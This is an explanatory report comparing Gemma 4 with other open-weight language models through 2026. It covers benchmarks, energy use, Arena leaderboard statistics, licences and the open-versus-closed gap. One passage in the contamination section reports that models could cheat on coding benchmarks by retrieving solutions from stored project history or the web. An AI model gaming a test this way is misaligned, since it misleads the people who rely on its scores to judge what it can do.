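| Qwen3.5-27B | Off | 37 | 25 million |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | On | 31 | 73 million |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | On | 37 | 100 million |

With thinking on, Qwen3.5-27B scores three points higher than Gemma but writes 2.5 times as many tokens, so its user would wait about 2.5 times as long on the same hardware at a similar speed. With thinking off, Qwen comes within two points of Gemma with thinking on, and writes about a third fewer tokens.

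With 4-bit weights, memory bandwidth would allow the 26B-A4B to generate tokens almost seven times as fast as the 31B. But it generates nearly twice as many tokens, so it would finish the whole test less than four times as fast.

In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026), two Oxford researchers, ran 86 open-weight models on seven benchmarks and measured the energy that the graphics processors used. Across 44 comparisons of the same model with and without thinking, thinking added a median of 4.5 points and multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average. Without thinking, Gemma 4 31B came within five points of the best result among models whose weights need up to 96 GB, using between a sixth and a quarter of the energy. The 26B-A4B without thinking scored 79.5, slightly more than IBM's Granite-4.2-30b with thinking, which used 27 times as much energy.

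### Contamination and test settings

If benchmark questions get into a model's training data, the model can repeat a memorised answer instead of solving the problem. A model that could solve 75% of new questions and had memorised a fifth of the test would score

20% + 80% × 75% = 80%.

Outsiders can't check how well Google filtered benchmark questions out of Gemma 4's training data. But the pre-training data ends in January 2025, so it can't contain the 2026 AIME problems, 89% of which the 31B model solved. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are older and easier to find online. Google gives no cut-off date for its post-training data, which could include even the AIME problems.

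Agent tests have a related weakness. Poolside found that models could cheat on all four coding and command-line benchmarks it used by finding the solution in a project's stored history or on the web. It removed the history from the affected tests before running its own models, but the Gemma scores it copied from Alibaba came from separate runs.

Test settings can change a score without any cheating. Alibaba reports a SWE-bench Verified score of 72.4 for Qwen3.5-27B in its model card and 75.0 in its April comparison. A limit on answer length can have a larger effect. Yang and Armour stopped the models after 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, depending on the test. With thinking on, the average share of answers that reached the limit rose from 3% to 17%, and the Qwen models' scores fell by a median of 0.7 points. When the researchers raised the limit for four models, one moved from last place to first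 on AIME 2026. Tight limits favour models that reason briefly, such as Gemma 4 31B, so a maker can improve its model's ranking by choosing the limit.

Small differences may also be due to chance. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 84% has a margin of error of about five points either way, while the makers' figures for Gemma and Qwen differ by only 1.2 points. On AIME, the two models differ by almost exactly 3.3 points, which is one problem.

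### Results from other evaluators

Gemma 4 also improves on Gemma 3 in *OmniStepBench* (2026), an academic benchmark for agents that work with text and other media. Gemma 3 27B scored 21.7 and Gemma 4 26B-A4B scored 36.5, even though the newer model uses far fewer weights per token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 47.2 and Qwen3.5-27B scored 49.5. Artificial Analysis also found that the 26B-A4B trailed Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on agent tasks, with a score of 32 against 44. Alibaba's lead on agent tasks therefore doesn't depend on its own scaffold, although the 23-point gap on SWE-bench might.

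Gemma did better in another academic study, *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026). Programmers refactor code to make it tidier without changing what it does. The researchers gave models faulty refactorings and asked whether each one changed the program's behaviour or stopped it from compiling. Gemma 4 31B was right in 96.5% of cases, the best result among four open-weight models, including the newer Qwen3.6-35B. It also beat the first run of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers ran each open-weight model only once, at a temperature of 0.5 instead of Google's recommended 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. So the 31B can judge a narrow question about code very well, even though it struggles with long programming tasks.

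There is less outside evidence on the 12B. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 12B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B* gives it 22 on a later version of the index, against 30 for the Qwen model. These numbers aren't comparable with the April scores, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests as models improve. By early December it had replaced most of them with harder ones, and the 31B's score had fallen from 39 to 4, below the median of 11 for open-weight models with 4 to 40 billion parameters. The 31B hadn't changed, but newer models of its size had moved well ahead. One of them, Qwen 3.8 27B, scored 52 in August, prompting Willison (2026) to call it "truly astonishing" in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

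## What did third place on the Arena leaderboard mean?

In early April 2026, voters compared answers without knowing which model wrote them, and they liked Gemma 4 31B's answers about as much as those of the best open models, two of which were more than twenty times its size. There were too few votes to determine the order of the top four, so finishing third rather than first or fourth meant little. By 22 November, the 31B had dropped to 84th of 427 open and closed models, although its score had hardly changed.

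### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena started in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena and later used the name LMArena. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and then learns the models' names.

According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena discards votes from conversations in which the user tried to find out a model's identity, votes on most copies of very common prompts, and votes from people who seem to choose at random. In July 2025, votes on the repeated prompts made up around 10% of the total.

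Counting wins alone would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single score. The share of votes that model A should get against model B depends only on the gap, which is A's score minus B's:

share for A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

The software finds the scores that make the actual votes most likely. These scores also allow comparisons between models that have never been paired in a vote. If A gets 60% of the votes against B, its odds are 3 to 2. If B also gets 60% against C, the method multiplies the odds and predicts 9 to 4, or 69%, for A against C.

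A few points make very little difference. At launch, GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, led Gemma 4 31B by five points:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−5 ÷ 400)) = 50.7%

In 1,000 votes between GLM-5 and Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5 should get about 507. Gemma 4 31B's 86-point lead over Gemma 3 27B is a big improvement for one generation, but voters would still prefer the older model's answer about 38% of the time.

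### The open models at launch

The table shows the leading open models from Google's launch chart and some lower-ranked ones. The third column is the share of votes the 31B should get against each model, according to the formula.

| Model | Score | Expected share for Gemma 4 31B | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1456 | 49% | 744B | 40B |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 1455 | 49% | 1,000B | 32B |
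| Gemma 4 31B | 1451 | – | 31B | 31B |
| Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B | 1450 | 50% | 397B | 17B |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 1442 | 51% | 25B | 4B |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1425 | 54% | 671B | 37B |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1416 | 55% | 675B | 41B |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1404 | 57% | 27B | 27B |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1365 | 62% | 27B | 27B |

A second table on the same Google page lists scores of 1452 for the 31B and 1441 for the 26B-A4B. That table is dated 2 April, and the chart probably shows the previous day's scores, since the similar chart in Google's launch post is dated 1 April. The chart's labels show that both Gemma 4 models answered in thinking mode.

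Google published no margins of error with these scores. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* does include them for 19 June, when the 31B had a margin of ±8 points, GLM-5 ±5, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.5 397B ±4 each. These are 95% confidence intervals. If the errors are independent, the margin for the gap between Gemma and GLM-5 is

√(8² + 5²) = 9.4 points,

nearly twice the actual gap at launch. The gaps to Kimi and Qwen were even smaller. The 31B's nine-point lead over the 26B-A4B, which Google ranked sixth, was also within the margin for that pair. The votes were therefore compatible with any position from first to sixth among open models. They did separate the 31B from DeepSeek V3.2 and everything below it in the table. The margins in April were probably no narrower than in June, because the model had fewer votes.

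A five-point gap means the higher-rated model should win 50.7% of its matchups against the other. It would take about 18,500 votes between the two models to clearly distinguish that result from a tie. By autumn, the 31B had 6,130 votes against all its opponents combined.

### "Outcompetes models 20x its size"

Google made this claim in its launch post without naming the models. Twenty times the 31B's size is about 614 billion parameters, and four models in the table are larger than that. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Gemma, so at best it matched them. Gemma beat DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3, which are both about 22 times its size, by 26 and 35 points. The claim is true of those two, although "outcompetes" is a strong word for winning 54% or 55% of the votes.

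The size comparison holds only for total parameters. All four of the larger models are mixtures of experts, with far fewer active parameters than total parameters. DeepSeek V3.2 uses 37 billion per token, 1.2 times as many as the 31B, and Mistral Large 3 uses 1.3 times as many. Qwen 3.5 397B tied with Gemma while using little more than half as many as the 31B. The 31B therefore needs remarkably little memory for a model at this level, but an ordinary amount of computation.

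The 26B-A4B has a better claim to efficiency, both in total parameters and in parameters used per token. It finished 17 points ahead of DeepSeek V3.2 and 26 ahead of Mistral Large 3, which have about 27 times as many parameters in total and use around ten times as many per token. Its expected shares of head-to-head votes against them are again modest, at 52% and 54%.

Arena's voters preferred Gemma 4 31B to both DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 27B, but in April Artificial Analysis ranked those two models level with each other and ahead of Gemma on its index of fixed tests.

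### From third place to 84th

Gemma 4's third place lasted less than a week. Arena added GLM-5.1 on 7 April, and it ranked above all the open models from the launch table. On 8 April the 31B was 29th among all models, open and closed, according to MUFG's *Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026), a Japanese bank's summary of the leaderboard.

| Date | 31B | 26B-A4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
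| 8 April 2026 | 29th | – | – |
| 19 June 2026 | 43rd (1451 ± 8) | 61st (1438 ± 8) | 157th (1366 ± 4) |
| Autumn 2026, before 22 November | 79th (1452 ± 7) | 102nd (1437 ± 7) | 205th (1365 ± 4) |
| 22 November 2026 | 84th | 107th | 211th |

The June figures are from the technical report and the later ones from Arena (2026).

In June, Google's table had seven open entries above the 31B: GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and two versions of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Only the first three led the 31B by more than the margin of error for each pair. Kimi K2.6 led by nine points, just inside its margin of 9.4. All seven are mixtures of experts with at least 744 billion parameters, so Google could still call the 31B the leading dense open model.

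By autumn, Arena ranked 15 entries with downloadable weights above Gemma 4, some of them released under their makers' own licences. None was from Alibaba, although Arena had added Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B in August. Arena's voters therefore presumably rated that model, whose index score had astonished Willison, below Gemma 4.

The 31B fell 55 places between 8 April and 22 November because developers kept releasing better models. Ranks exaggerate the change, since many models have nearly the same score. Arena publishes a "rank spread" for each model, the range of places consistent with the votes, and in autumn the 31B's ran from 60th to 100th. The leader on 22 November, Google's closed Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 1527. It should win 61% of the votes against a model 75 points behind, about the same advantage as the 31B has over Gemma 3 27B.

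Arena also has separate leaderboards for particular uses. The 31B did better with images, ranking second among open models and 20th overall in early May, according to LMArena's *Gemma-4 lands in Vision Arena as #2 & #4 open models*. For coding questions, Arena's ranking of 14 May 2026 gave it 1498 points, compared with 1527 for GLM-5.1 and 1563 for the best closed model, a version of Claude Opus 4.7. At those scores, GLM-5.1 should get 54% of the votes against the 31B.

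### Private testing

The most detailed criticism of Arena, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), came out a year before Gemma 4. It examined two million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had several models on the leaderboard and had complained to Arena that it showed one of them too rarely. Others were at universities such as Princeton and Stanford.

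The 2025 paper "The Leaderboard Illusion" found that a few companies, including Google, could test many versions of a model privately on Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many results raises a score even when all the versions are equally good. On Arena, about 4,000 votes give a margin of ±10 points, or a standard error of five. The highest of 27 such scores would on average be around ten points too high by luck, which is more than the gap between first and fourth place among the open models when Gemma 4 came out.

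LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that this bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every result and limit each company to perhaps three versions at a time. LMArena planned instead to state openly that every company may test several versions. It defended the practice in a statement quoted by The Decoder, saying that if testing helps developers suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing".

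Since September 2025, when Arena has tested a model anonymously, it has marked the model's score "preliminary" until the released version collects enough new votes.

Google evidently tested Gemma 4 in this way. The ranking in its launch post is dated 1 April, the day before the models were released and Arena added them to the public leaderboard. Google hasn't disclosed how many versions it tried. If luck had raised the 31B's score much, new votes should have brought it down, but the score was 1451 at launch and in June, and 1452 in autumn. This is only weak evidence, because the model has had few votes since its release. The steady score also doesn't rule out that Google picked the version whose manner voters liked best, because that advantage would last.

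### Unequal data

Companies can learn from the prompts and votes that Arena shares with them. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. One reason was that Arena showed some companies' models much more often than others'. A model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, ten times the highest rate for the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

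To test whether such data helps, the researchers trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a test set made from Arena-style prompts. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, it won 49.9%. So a developer can train for the kind of prompt that Arena's users write, but the experiment doesn't show how much that training would help with other work.

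Google could have used its share of the data for Gemma 4, but the technical report doesn't mention Arena data. So this criticism might apply, though there is no direct evidence that it does.

Gemma 4 has had fewer votes than some other models, which doesn't lower its score but makes it less certain. By autumn, an Alibaba model under the same Apache licence had almost 98,000 votes, about sixteen times as many as the 31B, and a closed Google model had 132,000. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to battles between models that appear often, so that they don't dominate the calculation. This change also widened the margins of error.

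Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but had officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the models dropped without notice, 64% were open. Dropping models makes scores less reliable because the Bradley-Terry method depends on results from different times being comparable. If users start to ask harder questions, a retired model keeps a score it earned on easier ones. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. Gemma 4 was still on the leaderboard in November, but this problem could affect its comparisons with older models.

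### Style and length

People may vote for an answer because it is long or neatly laid out. Arena tries to correct for this by adding a term to the formula:

share for A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(gap + style effect) ÷ 400))

The software estimates the scores and the effect of style together from the votes. If longer answers turn out to add 20 points, a model that leads its rival by 20 points only because it writes at length ends up level with it. According to Arena's changelog, style affects votes differently in its search leaderboard, where Arena went back to the formula without the style adjustment in August 2025 while it studied the matter.

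Arena found two more biases in 2026, when it began turning some ordinary chats into battles partway through. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if one from the same maker had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to its rating calculation to account for each bias.

Such terms can correct only for features that someone has measured, and a confident tone or flattery is harder to measure than the number of words or headings. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that these leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers to typical questions, and reveal little about performance on long tasks with real consequences.

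Gemma 4's results fit that description fairly well. Voters can be expected to prefer the 31B to Qwen 3.5 27B 57% of the time, but Qwen does better on long tasks with tools. Style could explain the difference, or Gemma might be better at the everyday questions people ask on Arena. No published analysis seems to separate the two explanations.

### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entered the leaderboard in second place, but users who downloaded it were puzzled to find it worse than models ranked below it. Arena had ranked a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". LMArena said that Meta should have made clear it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. On 22 November 2026, that version ranked 260th,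 49 places below Gemma 3 27B, which Google had released a month before Maverick.

Arena then tightened its rules in a policy dated 30 April 2026. A company must confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is identical to the one it will publish. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it has tested the public version. It also removes a model that isn't publicly available within two weeks of its score.

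There is no sign that Google submitted a special version of Gemma 4. Arena has listed the released models since launch day, and their scores have stayed within a few points of those Google advertised. By contrast, the customised version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted ranked far above the one people could download.

Arena has also started to measure some of what its votes miss. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks with tools, using signals such as how often users have to correct the model or try again. The changelog lists dozens of models added between then and late October, but no Gemma 4 models.

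## How does Gemma 4 compare with rival open-weight models?

In April 2026, Gemma 4 31B was one of the strongest open-weight models that could run on a single graphics card. By December, newer models of about the same size scored well above it on Artificial Analysis's tests. The largest open-weight models are even stronger, but they need several servers, so few of Gemma 4's users could run them.

### Size classes

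The highest-scoring open-weight model of December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has about 3 trillion parameters, nearly a hundred times as many as Gemma 4 31B. At 4 bits each, the parameters would take up 1,500 GB and fill the memory of 19 H100 GPUs, so most people who want to use Kimi have to pay someone to run it. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol.

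When Gemma 4 came out, the leaders among these very large models were Z.ai's GLM-5, under the permissive MIT licence, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, under a modified MIT licence that requires companies with very many users or high revenue to display the model's name. Among models that fit on one GPU, Gemma 4 31B's main rival was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, also under Apache 2.0. Arena's voters preferred the 31B, but Artificial Analysis rated the Qwen model slightly higher.

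Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October. It gives equal weight to office work, programming, science and a general category that covers factual recall and expert-level questions. The tests are much harder than before, so the scores below can't be compared with those from April.

| Class | Model | Maker | Parameters | Index score, version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
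| Several servers | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 3,000B | 46 |
| Several servers | Ergo | Amazon, US | 1,100B, 55B active | about 38 |
| One large server | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 552B, 16B active | 33 |
| One graphics card | Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba, China | 27B, all active | 20 |
| One graphics card | Nanbeige4.3-33B | BOSS Zhipin, China | 33B, all active | 20 |
| One graphics card | K2 Horizon MoVA | IFM, United Arab Emirates | 36B, 4B active | 14 |
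| One graphics card | MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | OpenBMB, China | 15B, 2.8B active | 11 |
| One graphics card | Muse Glimmer | Meta, US | 30B | 6 |
| One graphics card | Gemma 4 31B | Google, US | 31B, all active | 4 |

Artificial Analysis published these scores between October and December and revised the index slightly during that time, so a difference of a point or two means little. The best closed model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 59 in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

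### Does Gemma 4 still lead its class?

Gemma 4 31B never led its class on Artificial Analysis's index, because Qwen3.5-27B was already three points ahead in April. By November, two newer dense models led the class, Qwen 3.8 27B and Nanbeige4.3-33B. The research team of a Chinese recruitment platform released Nanbeige4.3-33B under Apache 2.0. It handles only text, while Gemma 4 31B also accepts images, but its 524K-token context window is twice as long as Gemma's.

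The two leaders have different strengths, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026). Nanbeige completed 30% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Qwen completed 6%. Qwen scored higher on FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a project's maintainer would accept a code change (15% to 11%), and on difficult expert questions (15% to 7%). Gemma 4 31B scored 0% on FrontierCode and on a slightly later version of Terminal-Bench.

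A score of 20 doesn't mean a model is five times as capable as one that scores 4, because the new tests are so hard that older models fail nearly every task in some of them. The index therefore no longer measures the easier work those models do well. High scores also take many tokens, with Qwen using 110,000 per task and Nanbeige 158,000. On a graphics card with 1,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, a 4-bit 27B model can generate at most about 60 tokens per second without a drafter, so a task of 110,000 tokens would take at least half an hour.

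On factual questions, the newer models differ from Gemma 4 mainly in declining to answer more often. Qwen 3.8 27B answered 17% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly and Nanbeige 12%, compared with about 20% for Gemma 4 31B. On the questions they didn't get right, Qwen gave a wrong answer 29% of the time, Nanbeige 18% and Gemma about 86%, and they declined to answer the rest. Artificial Analysis revised the questions in October, which may affect the comparison but is hardly enough to explain such a large gap.

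The 26B-A4B has also lost ground. In December, Artificial Analysis gave the Chinese model MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B a score of 11, the best for any open-weight model that uses fewer than 4 billion parameters per token. That group includes Gemma 4's 26B-A4B, which uses 3.8 billion. MiniCPM5 also needs less memory, about 7.5 GB at 4 bits, compared with at least 14.4 GB for the 26B-A4B.

That is still too much for most phones, so MiniCPM5 is not a direct rival to E2B and E4B. Version 5 of the index is also a poor way to compare phone models, because it consists largely of long professional tasks that people wouldn't run on a phone.

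The 31B compares better on Arena, where no Alibaba model with downloadable weights ranked above it in autumn. A user who mainly wants a pleasant chat model that runs on one graphics card may therefore have little reason to switch. Someone who wants an agent to write code or operate a computer has better options at the same size and, with Nanbeige, under the same licence.

### The Chinese laboratories

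Alibaba is Google's most direct competitor because it releases models in many sizes. It followed the Qwen 3.5 models of early 2026 with Qwen 3.6 and Qwen 3.8, and in July it previewed a version of Qwen 3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters. Alibaba doesn't release the weights of all its models, and it withheld those of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025.

The other four large Chinese developers compete mostly at the top:

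- Z.ai released GLM-5 in February, GLM-5.1 in April, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August.
- Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of it, as Franzen (2026) explains in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.
- DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April and an updated V4.1 Flash in October. V4.1 Flash has 18 times as many parameters as Gemma 4 31B but uses only about half as many for each token.
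- Xiaomi, better known for phones, released MiMo V2.5 Pro and then V2.6 Pro, which was among the top open-weight models until Kimi K3.1 Pro passed it.

These companies often sell access to a model before they publish its weights. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. GLM-5.3 came out on 18 August, but Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a catalogue of open models, dates the weights to 4 September. A model announced as open may therefore be closed for its first weeks, and its users depend on the company to release the weights as promised.

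### Meta after Llama 4

Meta did more than any other American company to popularise open weights with its Llama models, but it changed course after Llama 4 was poorly received in 2025. On 8 April 2026, six days after Gemma 4 came out, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* notes that Meta published no weights, architecture paper or methodology for Muse Spark. *Life After Llama* describes it as Meta's first AI model in a year.

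The closed period ended after four months, in August, when Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30B model for agent tasks, under Apache 2.0. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reports that Meta also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier. In an accompanying essay quoted by Fortune (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that the United States should make it easier for American open models to compete instead of restricting foreign ones. Muse Glimmer is the American model most like Gemma 4 31B in size and licence, and it scores only two points higher on the new index.

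Meta still keeps its strongest models closed. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 12 October it launched Muse Wonder, a family of closed models that it said could compete at the technological frontier (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*).

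Three days later, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company gave it additional safety training because of the risks of open weights. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects and runs a campaign for American open models, thinks it is most likely Muse Spark 1.2 with this training added (*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, 2026). If so, Meta kept its August promise, but only after it had two newer closed generations to sell.

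Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open runs on a desktop, by which it means two Apple Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each. The weights would take up 1,632 GB at 16 bits, so they fit only when compressed. At 8 bits, the machines would have to read 42 GB per token at 1,200 GB/s, which limits them to about 29 tokens per second if each holds half the layers and they take turns. That speed is usable, and impressive for a model of this size, but Gemma 4 needs far less powerful hardware.

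### Mistral

When Gemma 4 came out, one of the larger models available was Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral, with 675 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence. In October 2026 Mistral announced Mistral Large 4, which scored 38 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use. GLM-5.3 had scored 48.6 a few weeks earlier, and K2-Horizon-375B, a smaller model that IFM had already released under Apache 2.0, had scored 37.8. Mistral had not published Large 4's weights by 17 October, when Lambert discussed the model.

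### The other American makers

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, in versions with about 120 and 20 billion parameters, but keeps its main GPT models closed. The larger version was its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, according to Interconnects, and was released under the Apache 2.0 licence. It is also the latest OpenAI model in the timeline of key open-weight models in *Open Language Models*, which Lambert presented at Harvard in October 2026.

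Nvidia had already released Nemotron 3 when Gemma 4 came out, and it announced Nemotron 4 Super on 1 December. In a lecture, Lambert places Nemotron between open weights and open source, because Nvidia publishes much of the training data but not all. Nvidia has a commercial reason to support open models. If a few large AI companies bought most of its chips, those companies could design their own chips and cut Nvidia's profits (Lambert, 2026, *Open-source AI without Jensen*).

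The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is the most open of the rival developers. It publishes the training data and code for Olmo 3 and its earlier Olmo models along with the weights, so researchers can study how the data affects the models. Researchers can't do this with Gemma 4. Arcee, a small American company, released Trinity Large, a model with about 400 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0 in January 2026.

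Poolside's Laguna XS.2, also released under Apache 2.0, is closer to Gemma 4's size, with 33.4 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* says that Poolside released the model five weeks after starting to train it. Poolside used 2,048 Nvidia H200 processors for pre-training and reused the software and data preparation from its larger model, M.1. A lead among models of this size is hard to keep because a well-equipped competitor can build a new one in little more than a month.

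Newer American entrants aimed higher. Reflection announced its first model, Beam, in early October. Thinking Machines launched Inkling 2 Small in November as a closed model and promised to release its weights later. Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on the new index, 18 points more than its predecessor, but generated about four times as many tokens per task (Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026)).

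Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, surprising observers because it had shut its advanced AI laboratory in July. Lambert puts Ergo's score at about 38, the best for an American open-weight model (*Podcast #21*, 2026). He recalls Amazon's chief executive saying that customers want a good open model and worry about depending on Chinese ones.

### Licences

In *Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed*, published by Interconnects in April, Lambert welcomed the move to Apache 2.0 and credited mostly Chinese laboratories with setting the standard. He hoped that custom terms like Google's and Meta's would prove to be a phase of about 18 months.

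For small models that has largely come true, but several makers of very large ones have moved the other way.

| Model | Weights released in 2026 | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | April | Apache 2.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | June | MIT |
| Muse Glimmer (30B) | August | Apache 2.0 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | September | Apache 2.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | September | Z.ai's own licence |
| Muse Spark Open (816B) | October | Meta's own licence |
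| Nanbeige4.3-33B | November | Apache 2.0 |
| Ergo (1,100B) | December | Revenue sharing, with a use policy |

Bochinski (2026), in *The Kimi K3 Moment*, mentions the MIT licence as part of GLM-5.2's appeal, but Z.ai replaced it for the next version.

Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open resembles the Gemma terms that Google had just abandoned. It includes a list of acceptable uses and covers derivatives. According to Lambert, it also applies to the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether a developer can safely train another model on them. A company must display "Built with Muse" on its products, and if its whole business earns more than $20 million a month, it needs a separate agreement with Meta. The licence allows internal research and applications.

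The revenue condition probably explains why the large models have different licence terms from the small ones. Most people can run a 31B model themselves, so there is little hosting income to share. A trillion-parameter model reaches most of its users through hosting companies, which could keep all their income from it under Apache 2.0. Lambert expects many developers to ignore Meta's terms and Meta to pursue only serious violations. A company with cautious lawyers can't rely on that, so Gemma 4 remains the simpler choice for it.

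### How far do open models trail closed ones?

Recent estimates range from about three months to ten. The most recent comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. The method has three steps:

1. Take an open-weight model's score and the day its weights became public.
2. Find the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached that score or a higher one.
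3. Count the days between the two dates.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. To measure how far behind open models are on a later date, Raschka counts the days to that date rather than to the release. By 3 December, Kimi's gap was 93 days. Ergo scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days before 3 December. The best closed model on that date, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

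The result depends on the starting point. Kimi was already available through Moonshot's paid service on 23 October, and using that date gives a gap of only 52 days. But Raschka points out that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

Other researchers have used different tests and periods.

| Estimate | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index, best open model on one day | 3 months |
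| Epoch AI | Its own capabilities index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, when GLM-5.2 led the open models | 3.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Epoch AI, a research group, previously estimated the average lag at three months. Its newer estimate corresponds to eight points on its index, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses nearly the same method as Raschka, found that DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024, but DeepSeek V4 Pro was only 2.2 months behind in 2026.

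Open models trail closed ones by more on private tests than on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* collected about 110 results and found that open models trailed by roughly twice as long when the questions were secret. The gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, also grew from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis changed its index, though neither model had changed. Kimi scored 55 and Opus 58 on the old version. On version 5, which relies on private questions or answers for 60% of its weight, Kimi scored 46 and Opus still scored 58.

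Makers of open models may train more heavily for the public tests, or public questions may have got into their training data. The private tests may also contain harder kinds of work, at which closed models are better. Version 5 changed both the secrecy and the tasks, so it can't separate these explanations. The private results are probably the better guide for someone who wants to use a model on their own documents or code, which no developer has trained for. Those results suggest a lag closer to nine months than three.

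These figures all describe the largest open models. Gemma 4 31B was further behind even when it was new. Its index score in April matched that of GPT-5 (low reasoning), which OpenAI had released in August 2025. By Raschka's method, it lagged by at least eight months on mostly public tests.

### Did Gemma 4 restore an American lead?

In April, Gemma 4 31B was the top American open-weight model on Arena and about level with the best Chinese ones. Interconnects judged that it rivalled Qwen3.5-27B, then the leader in its class, and wrote that "winds are shifting" for open models built in America. Gemma 4's Apache licence removed a legal obstacle that had put companies off earlier Gemma models.

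But Gemma 4 matched the Chinese models on one leaderboard for less than a week, and Qwen3.5-27B was ahead of it on Artificial Analysis's index from the start. In July, investors were still looking for an American open model as powerful as the Chinese ones, according to Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026). Lambert wrote in October that, without Muse Spark Open and Beam, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. His campaign gives him a reason to stress how far behind American models are, but the index scores support him. The four 2026 models in his Harvard timeline are all Chinese, and the timeline includes no Gemma models.

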